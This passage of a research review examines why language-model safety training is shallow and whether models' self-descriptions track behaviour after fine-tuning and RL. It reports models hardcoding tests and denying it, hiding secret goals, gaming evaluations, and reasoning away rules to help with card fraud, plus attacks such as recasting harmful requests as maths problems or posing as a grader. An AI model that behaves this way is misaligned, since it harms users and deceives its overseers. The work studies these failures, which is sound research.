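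Qi's team tested two remedies. The first trains the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the training examples the refusal came only after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. People and models rarely write such incoherent text. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers only 2.8% of the time when its answer began with five harmful tokens, and 4.5% when it began with forty. It also diverged more from the base model at later token positions than it had before. Its win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

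The second remedy protects the opening tokens when someone fine-tunes the model later. It multiplies the gradient for each token by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original chat model. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has tripled a token's probability, w is 0.2 if β is 2 but 0.95 if β is 0.1, so the early tokens soon stop changing while later ones continue. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests. With the constraint, the figure was 4.6%. Harmless fine-tuning on summaries raised it to 23.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it, and the summaries were about equally good. The constraint did cost some accuracy on school-level mathematics, 37.4% against 41.7%.

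This second remedy works only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to apply it. The first changes the weights themselves and made the model more durable under harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the protection. In the published 2025 version of the paper, Qi and colleagues also note that shallowness does not explain every weakness of safety training.

### Why training stops there

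Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to the contexts that training covers. In SFT, people don't write examples that start to help with something harmful and then refuse. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a half-written harmful answer, so it isn't penalized for how it would continue one.

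Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a proof for gradient-based training on a measure of harm. The gradient at position t is the covariance

Cov( E[harm | tokens up to t], ∇ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) )

If every continuation is harmless after ten tokens of refusal, the expected harm no longer depends on the eleventh token. The covariance is then zero, and training changes nothing at that position. The same algebra holds for any reward. In the invented coding model, RL should act most strongly on the tokens that determine whether the model hard-codes an answer, and hardly at all on the code that follows automatically.

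Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a related explanation for SFT and DPO, which is that the base model can already continue a refusal. In SFT, the push on a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, so a token at 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the push of a token at 0.5. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the model's probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε) wherever the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where C caps how sensitive the model's raw scores are to its weights. But in their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the exact next token levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, so it no longer shows that the gradient is small. They accept that real models show only a softer version of the effect.

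The data may contribute too. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, finds that the early tokens often contain what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one.

Safety training does not have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 more than standard DPO did, averaging 9.0 against 3.3 on the paper's scale. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before it decides how to respond. The change in the model's probabilities is then spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Young's result roughly predicts this pattern, since the outcome stays open until the decision.

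### Models that reason first

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign that four open models, with up to about 20 billion weights, noticed harm partway through their reasoning and changed their decision about whether to answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning whether the final answer would be a refusal. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The first word itself was a much weaker predictor, so the information came from the model's processing of the request.

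An early signal is not necessarily a flaw, because many requests are plainly harmful or harmless. A second test gives better evidence that the later reasoning matters little. The researchers stopped the reasoning after a fifth of its usual length and sampled eight final answers from that point. The answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse, and the remaining reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Between 15% and 34% of full reasoning traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and compliance, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

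Training methods meant to improve safety reasoning didn't fix this. One reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. The model became more reluctant in general without getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on the model, and longer reasoning doesn't reliably make refusal deeper. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that reasoning helped the gpt-oss models and GLM-4.5-Air resist stronger attacks but made various Qwen3 models more vulnerable. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that its measure of lost safety under perturbation rose from 20.8% with 2,048 tokens of reasoning to 33.1% with 4,096.

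### Recognising harm without refusing

Other researchers look for refusal inside the network. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) finds one direction in each model's activations that is necessary and sufficient for refusal. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) examines the weights and links safe behaviour to a small set of them. A single direction in the activations doesn't imply a small set of weights, because weights in many layers can contribute to it. Similarly, in the work by Yang's team, tiny shifts across thousands of neurons added up to less toxic text.

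*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds are closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability. Still, strengthening any of the directions affected behaviour in much the same way, which the paper attributes to a shared core.

The finding closest to the hypothesis is that recognising harm and refusing are separate. In the models studied in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), internal states cluster by whether the request is harmful at the end of the user's instruction, and by whether the model refuses at the formatting tokens just after it. Harmfulness and refusal don't always coincide. In one specially designed task, strengthening the direction in the internal states that represents harmfulness had the opposite effect on the reply from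 strengthening the direction for refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises this work as showing that a model may still represent a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed its refusal.

Something similar can happen in the middle of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) compared the model's internal state at the last token it had written with its state at an inserted marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. As responses grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easy to tell apart at the marker but remained hard to tell apart at the last written token. The model evidently had information about harm that it barely used as it continued writing.

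Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, report a comparable gap in reasoning models. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal states and applied it throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the estimated likelihood of refusal stayed high during most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. A small group of attention heads drove the drop, and switching off some of them reduced harmful answers to below 10%.

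The team interprets the high score as an intention to refuse, but it may show only that the model recognised the harm. They trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, so harm and refusal always occurred together in its examples. Even if the score reflects only recognition of harm, the model still failed to act on what it recognised.

The study is also one of the few here that covers models trained with RLVR, and it doesn't identify RLVR as the cause of the drop. Some RLVR models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and the study also included models trained to imitate the reasoning of stronger ones.

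### Drifting back

Safety training that reaches deep into a response may still not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that aligned models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned further, which they call elasticity. Performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was near its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. They explain this by treating training as data compression. On this account, further fine-tuning disturbs what the model learned from alignment far more than what it learned from pretraining, because the pretraining dataset is far larger.

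*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes rebound, a less intuitive part of the theory. Models that Ji's team trained on more aligned examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on examples of the opposite kind. Depth of alignment here means distance from the pretrained behaviour, rather than alignment at later tokens. Rebound is therefore compatible with the greater durability that Qi's team saw after recovery training, mainly under harmless fine-tuning.

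In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) later tested whether a value taught through documents survives unrelated fine-tuning. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that favour compassion towards animals and another on questions and answers with similar content, then fine-tuned both on unrelated instructions. The table gives scores on 26 questions about animal welfare.

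| | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first 2,500 examples removed most of the documents' advantage. After that, both scores rose, but the second model's rose faster and closed the rest of the gap. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list durable values among their contributions, but these scores don't support that. They note that an earlier study by Tice and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because it taught the value before instruction training rather than after. The initial lead is also hard to interpret because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

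In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that later training with ordinary SFT greatly reduced the compassion score, while RL with a reward for general helpfulness did not. This matches evidence that RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, though here the model kept a value expressed in its answers rather than a skill. But the reward didn't oppose compassion, and the result comes from one small model. A later section covers how beliefs a model learned from documents failed to steer its behavior in subsequent training.

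### How far the comparison goes

When a model represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway, its behaviour conflicts with its assessment of the request, not with a belief about itself. A model could detect harm perfectly and still be wrong about how often it refuses. These refusal experiments compare behaviour with internal signals. Testing the hypothesis would require asking the model to predict its refusals and comparing the prediction with its behaviour.

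The order of training also differs. Models probably learn much of what they know about harm in pre-training, and safety training then adds refusals. Under the hypothesis, a developer first teaches the rule, and RL later rewards breaking it. The closest equivalent in work on safety training is fine-tuning that removes refusals, but those experiments mostly used SFT rather than RL.

The explanation for why safety training is shallow may apply to training on coding tasks better than the results do. Training has little direct effect on how a model behaves in contexts it rarely reaches, and coding tasks rarely lead it to discuss its values. The model's description of itself could therefore stay the same whether or not the update was sparse, although the experiments with insecure code show that it doesn't always.

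To test this, researchers could use Qi's measurement on a character-trained model's statements of its own rules, tracking how much the probability of each token changes during RL that rewards breaking those rules. If only the opening tokens' probabilities changed, the model might stop giving its old description unprompted but still be able to complete it when given the first words.

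## Do models' descriptions of themselves keep up with their behaviour?

Researchers study how a model describes itself by giving it a personality questionnaire, asking it to predict its own behaviour, or asking it to list the rules it follows. They can compare the predictions and rules directly with what the model does. To check questionnaire answers, they first have to decide what behaviour each trait implies, for instance that a model that calls itself agreeable should give in to users more often.

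Without a baseline, a correct self-description is little evidence that a model is describing its own behaviour. Suppose the invented coding model says before RL that it rarely games tests. This is true of most assistants, including this one, so a model that had learned about assistants only from its training text would give the same answer. Researchers can check for this by comparing the answer with what other models say about themselves, or with what the same model says about AI assistants in general. This matters for the hypothesis because a description that never depended on the model's own behaviour won't change when the behaviour does, whichever weights RL has altered.

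### Naming a trained habit

The best-known evidence that models' descriptions of themselves follow their behaviour is *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), by Betley, Bao and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without naming it, then asked the models about it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on risky choices described its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on insecure code and could say that its code was insecure. In another setting, a model learned to steer conversations so that the user would say a particular word, and then had to identify the word.

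In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. They compared a rank-1 adapter on one layer with a rank-32 adapter on every layer. The table shows the share of answers that described the trained habit correctly.

| Trained habit | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers |
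|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

A very small update can change a model's behaviour and its self-description together. The team also replaced the adapter with a single vector added to the model's activations. With the better of two methods for finding the vector, the model described its insecure code correctly 87% of the time. Vectors for risk-taking had little effect on descriptions of code, and vice versa; in these cases the model answered correctly only 10% to 22% of the time.

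*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes similar results with vectors as a sign that the models' self-awareness is partly introspective. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes risk more prominent everywhere, which changes both the model's choices and how it describes itself. Some of the test questions, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety, also closely resemble the choices it was trained on. In terms of the formula for small updates, the update overlaps with the gradients of both the description and the behaviour.

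Work by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also summarises, is harder to explain this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights for how much each attribute of an option should count. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Knowing how assistants usually behave would not have helped them, because the weights were random.

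These habits were mostly broad, though, and RL on coding tasks might teach a narrow one. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that models are much worse at describing a habit that appears only after a specific trigger. Gaming tests only when they are faulty could be a habit of this kind.

### Misaligned and back again

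If a model's descriptions of itself follow its behaviour, they should also change back when a developer undoes the training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They made the models broadly harmful by supervised fine-tuning on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

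The team measured harmfulness with 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice. The models also assessed themselves on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. Some questions asked for a direct choice or a rating. Others asked the model to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more harmful.

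| Training data | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Misaligned | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | Realigned | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | Misaligned | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | Realigned | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to zero on both measures. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79, where 1 would mean both measures put the models in the same order. The models' descriptions of themselves therefore changed in the same direction as their behaviour at both stages, even though the prompt contained no examples of that behaviour.

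The trivia result is open to another interpretation. When a model trained to answer questions wrongly is asked whether it is good or evil, "evil" may be just another wrong answer. In the code results, which don't have this problem, the self-assessments changed about as much as the behaviour.

After realignment, the trivia models, mainly the two smaller versions, described themselves as nearly harmless but still gave many harmful answers. This looks like the hypothesised gap, in which a model's self-description recovers before its behaviour does. But Vaugrante and colleagues sampled ten responses to each harmfulness prompt and counted only the worst one. A model that gave one very harmful answer in ten would score high on harmfulness and could still be right to call itself mostly harmless.

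### A bias that the reasoning leaves out

The models in these experiments learned their habits through SFT on examples chosen by researchers. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary forum write-up, examines RL instead, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The model acted as a loan officer and wrote out its reasoning before each recommendation. GRPO rewarded it for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American one.

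After training, the model followed this rule in about 99.5% of new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of responses, up from 42.8% before RL, usually while summarising the application. When two applicants differed only in nationality, it described the same $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

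The researchers point out, as Betley does in an essay on split personas, that RL can't reinforce what a model never writes. They also tried other biases, such as favouring applicants by age or education. After RL, the model tended to mention an attribute as a reason more often if mentioning it had correlated with correct recommendations before RL, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. These changes were small, while the recommendations changed almost completely.

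This supports the idea that RL can change behaviour without changing what a model says about it. However, the experiment only measured the reasons the model gave while deciding. If asked separately how it treats Canadians and Americans, the model might have answered correctly. Chat models may also avoid citing nationality in a loan decision, regardless of what they have learned.

### Personality questionnaires

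Models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour much less well outside experiments that implant a habit. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models standard questionnaires about personality and self-control. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether they change a moral judgement to match the user's opinion.

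Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in humans, against 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance. Persona prompts changed models' descriptions of themselves more than their behaviour. Asking for an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on how often models gave in to the user (0.03).

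The models may have described themselves accurately even though their questionnaire answers failed to predict how they behaved in the task. In people, agreeableness may go with conformity, but a language model could be polite and considerate in most conversations and still stick to its moral judgements.

Han and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models' answers about their personality varied about 40% less across repeats of the same questions. Post-training therefore seems to give a model a more stable description of itself, but that description may still be inaccurate.

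### Predicting one's own behaviour

Asking a model to predict its own behaviour doesn't require assuming that it has human traits. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations, each covering many conditions, and found that such predictions were mostly generic.

The main score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates across those conditions. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation that a straight line explains, so a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6% and 0.35 to about 12%. These percentages are only a rough guide because the study's figures are averages over many combinations of model and evaluation.

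| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
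| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Other models' answers about themselves therefore predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Averaging may explain part of that advantage, since the average of several predictions is usually less noisy than a single one. But Blandfort and Pawar still found almost no sign of self-knowledge when they compared answers without averaging. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

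Noise in the measured rates explains only some of the low scores. The typical informed self-prediction reached only 27% of the highest correlation possible with that noise. The models also did not make good use of their own records. When a model was given its measured rates in some conditions, it predicted its rates in the others with a correlation of 0.19, while a separate model given the same record achieved 0.28.

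In some evaluations, models also had little distinctive behaviour to describe. For reward hacking, only about 10% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, because the models mostly cheated in the same situations. The other models' average behaviour predicted a model's reward hacking with a correlation of 0.89.

Correlation also misses the kind of error the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model games 40%, 50% and 60% of tests in three programming languages but predicts 0%, 1% and 2%. The correlation is perfect, even though the predictions are far too low. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also measured the average error, and found that direct self-reports were on average 0.19 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. On PropensityBench, which tests whether models misuse tools under pressure, they were 0.42 too low. Part of this underestimation comes from asking models about themselves, since on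 evaluations of harmful behaviour their direct predictions were 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

This can be consistent with *Tell Me About Yourself* because the two studies test different kinds of self-description. A model trained to take risks everywhere may be able to say that it likes risk, but not in which situations it takes more. Training on a single habit can also make a model unlike other assistants, so the generic answer no longer describes it well. Neither study compares the same model before and after RL.

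### A reward that made facts harder to state

A small experiment with recipes suggests that RL can also damage a model's ability to state things it knew before. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. All training used a rank-8 adapter with about 3.4 million trainable parameters, equal to 0.04% of the model's parameter count.

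For SFT, the model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, a program replaced the five banned ingredients with substitutes, and the model trained on the results. For RL, the model wrote eight recipes for each of 300 dishes, and GRPO rewarded each recipe based on how many of the banned ingredients it left out. The model was not told about the rule in either case. Agarwal then tested each version on 100 new dishes.

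| | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ingredient list contains none of the five | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Its list for a professional chef contains at least one | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| Ingredients it names as ones it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The chef question is about ordinary cooking, so a model that had only learned a rule for its own behaviour should still have answered it correctly. Instead, the model stopped naming the five ingredients in almost every context. Agarwal had expected RL to preserve more knowledge than SFT, but RL preserved less. The reward depended only on the absence of certain words, while SFT also trained the model on the rest of each recipe.

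This counts against the idea that reward training preserves declarative knowledge. Most studies of forgetting found that RL preserved more than SFT, but their SFT examples usually came from other models or datasets. Here the SFT examples were the model's own recipes with a few words replaced, so SFT also had the advantage of staying close to what the model would write. The adapter was also tiny, so a small update wasn't enough to preserve the answers about chefs.

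The model may have retained the information about what chefs use and only become less likely to write it down. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a traditional recipe for a certain dish contains garlic, would have helped to distinguish this from a loss of the information itself. But information that the model doesn't output is of little use to anyone relying on its description of its rules.

Agarwal tried two remedies. The first rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out when it spoke for itself and including them when it described a chef. The model went back to including them almost everywhere, and only about 3% of its own lists avoided all five. The second added 20 questions and answers about the rule to the SFT data, with each answer naming all five ingredients. When asked what it avoids, the model still named an average of only 0.16 of the five.

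The paper also reports that the model could predict its own choice of ingredients with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Agarwal concludes that the model has trouble only with listing its rules on request. But the 87.8% figure can hardly describe the SFT and GRPO models in the table. Those models avoided all five ingredients in about 90% of their lists, whereas the model in the data behind the figure avoided garlic only 19% of the time.

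The result may not carry over to the invented coding model. The recipe reward penalised words that the model needed to answer the other questions. A reward for passing faulty tests doesn't penalise a sentence such as "I never game tests", so the model could still be able to recite its rule. Agarwal tested only one small model and one harmless rule, and the model had no trained character for the reward to oppose. A later section covers experiments in which the reward opposed a trained character.

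### Training models to report on themselves

Developers can try to train a model to describe itself accurately. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They tested it on long tasks in which it had a secret goal, such as getting a user's email address, and instructions not to reveal it. The model always denied having a secret goal before the training, but afterwards it admitted to one almost every time and rarely claimed to have one when it didn't.

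The training changed what the model said about its secret goals without significantly changing how often it achieved them. But the goals were written in the prompt, so the model only had to become willing to reveal something it could read, which is easier than describing a habit stored in its weights.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known habit, and then trained a single adapter that makes each copy state its habit. The adapter could also get new models to state habits that were absent from its training data. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour of 59% of the models in AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to hide what they do, compared with 53% for the next best method.

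One AuditBench model hardcoded test cases when a programming problem was impossible and never admitted it when asked directly. With the introspection adapter attached, this model and another AuditBench model described their hidden behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers. When the adapter was trained on a model that already had the behaviour, the rates were 8% to 10%. AuditBench models have extra training not to confess, so their silence without the adapter doesn't show what ordinary training would do.

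Shenoy and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models of three sizes, which acquired their habits without that extra training. With an adapter, the smallest named its habit 37.7% of the time and the largest, with 14 billion weights, 77.3%. Without an adapter, all three did so less than 10% of the time. That rate is much lower than in the experiments by Bozoukov and colleagues, perhaps because Bozoukov's team asked questions that pointed to the habit, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" Shenoy's team asked general questions about unusual behaviour.

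Introspection adapters can also produce false reports. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tested one on seven Qwen3-14B models with different hidden habits, it described some of the habits every time but never described the others. For the habits it missed, more than 95% of its answers described a wrong habit.

As an alternative, Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for each model. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts with those on ordinary prompts, and use the average difference as a direction that represents the habit. The adapter keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. This method detected all seven habits and produced about half as many false reports, but it requires the fine-tuning data. Kutsyk and Zieliński suspect that, without such help, a model falls back on generic claims it learned in character training, such as being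 helpful and harmless. That would partly explain why a model's description of itself can stay the same after its behaviour has changed.

A developer could also train a model directly on records of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar first repeated a method by Binder and colleagues that teaches a model to predict features of its next response, such as the second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6% on kinds of behaviour left out of the training. But it hardly improved at describing its general tendencies, with the average correlation going from 0.18 to 0.19.

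They then trained four models to predict how readily they agree with statements. All four improved, but the training also changed how readily they agreed. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so its description of itself was partly out of date. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed more than twice as much, yet its predictions matched its new behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for its old behaviour.

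Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this happens because a model's self-knowledge and its behaviour depend on the same weights. If a developer trained the invented coding model to say that it games 60 faulty tests in 100, the training might change the actual rate to 50 or 70. The developer would then have to measure the rate again and perhaps repeat the training with the new figure.

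## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards breaking a trained character?

The hypothesis predicts that if researchers teach a model a rule and then reward it for breaking that rule (opposing RL), its behaviour will change but what it says about itself won't. Khursheed and colleagues have run most of this experiment on gpt-oss-20b. They recorded what the model did and how it reasoned, but they don't report asking it about its rules after the opposing RL.

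### Five rules, with and without reasons

The constitution required the model, gpt-oss-20b, never to game an evaluation, to be honest, to avoid serious harm, to favour America, and to prefer six cheeses, such as Colby, to six others, such as Stilton. Before character training, the model already partly followed the first three rules but had no preference for American companies or Colby. The last two rules therefore served as markers, since any such preference had to come from the training.

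The team wrote three versions of the constitution. The first only stated the rules. The second said the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. In that version, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Li's team had found that explaining the values behind rules makes a model less likely to reinterpret the rules. In this experiment, the reasons made little consistent difference after opposing RL, so most of the results below pool the versions.

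Each version went through three stages of training. The first used 25 million tokens of synthetic documents. The second used 5,104 questions with answers, about 2,000 of them on the constitution and the rest on mathematics and code. gpt-oss-20b wrote the answers and was instructed to refer explicitly to the relevant rules in its reasoning. The third stage was 60 steps of GRPO, with a Claude model as the judge. An answer earned 1 if it broke no rule and helped the user, and 0 otherwise. For the two versions that gave a reason for the rules, this stage also trained what the model says about itself. Some prompts asked the model why it behaves as it does, and the judge rewarded the reason in its constitution.

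Afterwards, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. When the researchers asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with the loyalty version cited benefits to America.

However, character training left some gaps between the rules and the behaviour, and opposing RL can't have caused these because they were there before it began. On programming tasks with contradictory tests, taken from real software projects, the character-trained models cheated about as often as the original model. In a staged office dilemma, models trained on two of the three versions took harmful actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of samples, compared with 2.4% for the original.

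### A reward for answering harmful requests

The first opposing reward worked against the rule on harm. The team took harmful requests from a public test set and had another model rewrite each as a formal mathematics problem, with variables, an objective and constraints. During RL, the model saw each request in both forms, and a judge scored how fully each answer delivered what the user wanted. The reward was that score for rewritten requests and its negative for plain ones, so it was highest when the model refused plain harmful requests and answered mathematical ones.

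The constitution explicitly covers this trick. All three versions state that "a harmful request stays harmful however it is phrased or presented", so the reward favoured breaking the rule.

The table shows the percentage of 313 new requests, rewritten as mathematics, that received a seriously harmful answer. The last column uses the constitution judge's scores for every prompt except the rewritten harmful ones.

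| Steps of opposing RL | Original gpt-oss-20b | Character-trained | Character-trained, constitution still rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | at most 1.4 | at most 1.4 |
| 60 | 82 | 60 | 16 to 32 |
| 120 | 92 | 85 to 91 | 57 to 73 |

Character training delayed the change but didn't prevent it. The ranges in the last column come from six single runs, one for each version and starting point, and every run ended with the rate still well above zero. The same constitution reward slowed the change less in the original model, whose rate was 67% after 60 steps.

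The rule against harm did not cause the delay. Khursheed and colleagues deleted that rule from the version without reasons, repeated the character training, and applied the same opposing RL. After 60 steps the model gave harmful answers to 58.7% of the requests, within the range of 55.0% to 64.3% for models that had learned the rule. All of these models had started at or below about 1%.

That low starting rate may explain the delay, because RL can only strengthen answers that a model already gives. The algorithm compared answers in groups of 16 per request. If 8% of answers are harmful, about 74% of groups contain at least one harmful answer, compared with about 15% of groups if only 1% of answers are harmful. These figures are rough because the published rates count requests rather than answers and the judge also gave partial credit. Harmful answers can still become common when the starting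 rate is zero. In a separate run on the original gpt-oss-20b, the signal for the reward was an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. The model at first gave no harmful answers after that opening, but after 150 steps it gave them for 96% of requests.

RL without the harmful reward had a much smaller effect. When the team replaced the rewritten harmful requests with harmless ones, the character-trained models ended at about the same rate as the original gpt-oss-20b before any RL.

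The models also still refused nearly all harmful requests written in plain words, which complicates any test of their self-knowledge. After this training, a model that says "I refuse harmful requests" is right about plain requests but wrong about mathematical ones, so an examiner who doesn't specify the format could get an answer that is mostly true.

### Arguing the rule away

By step 120, the character-trained models still referred to their rules, but in 92% of their harmful answers the preceding reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL. One model's reasoning described a shiv as "just a small weapon". The original model often gave no justification and seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

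Researchers call this motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. A judge model labeled the answers after reading only the request and the reasoning, and labels from a second judge in another model family mostly matched. For the character-trained models, about 86% of harmful answers came with reasoning that described the request as harmful or considered whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. In 72% of those cases, the character-trained models narrowed the rule until it no longer covered the request, compared with 25% of such cases for the original.

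In one example, a user asks how to shop online with stolen card details. The model with assigned rules correctly cites "Rule 5" by number and describes it as a rule against serious harm. It then reasons that it may answer because the crime is non-lethal and puts nobody's life or body at risk. The actual rule covers "crimes that injure others" and does not mention lethality.

This supports part of the hypothesis, because the rule was still available to the model after RL taught it to break the rule. But the model's account of what the rule covers had shifted along with its behaviour. If an examiner asked whether its rules allow help with card fraud, the model might answer yes. A model could therefore recite a rule's heading correctly but misdescribe its content in a way that makes its conduct look permissible.

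The judge saw only the final answers, so the opposing reward did not score the reasoning directly. Character training had shaped the reasoning, because its demonstrations taught the models to consult their rules before answering. RL then rewarded one outcome of that consultation. The original model had no such habit for RL to change, which may explain much of the difference between 92% and 34%. It could also produce excuses when the prompt supplied one. In the run with the supposed grader, 94% of its harmful answers followed reasoning that cited the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply.

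After 60 steps of opposing RL, the team tested two ways of reminding the models of their rules. Putting the whole constitution in the model's instructions made harmful answers less common in all 12 models. Starting the model's reasoning with "Before answering, let me check this request against my constitution." did so in 11 of the 12, compared with a neutral opening that restated the problem. Most of the effect of RL remained in both cases, which suggests that the models hadn't merely stopped thinking of their rules.

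The two openings led to different outcomes in 677 of 3,458 pairs of request and model. In 524 of those 677, the model refused after the reminder but answered after the neutral opening. If the other 153 went the opposite way, the reminder lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 11 percentage points. So consulting the constitution affects some decisions, but after this RL a model usually consults it and answers anyway.

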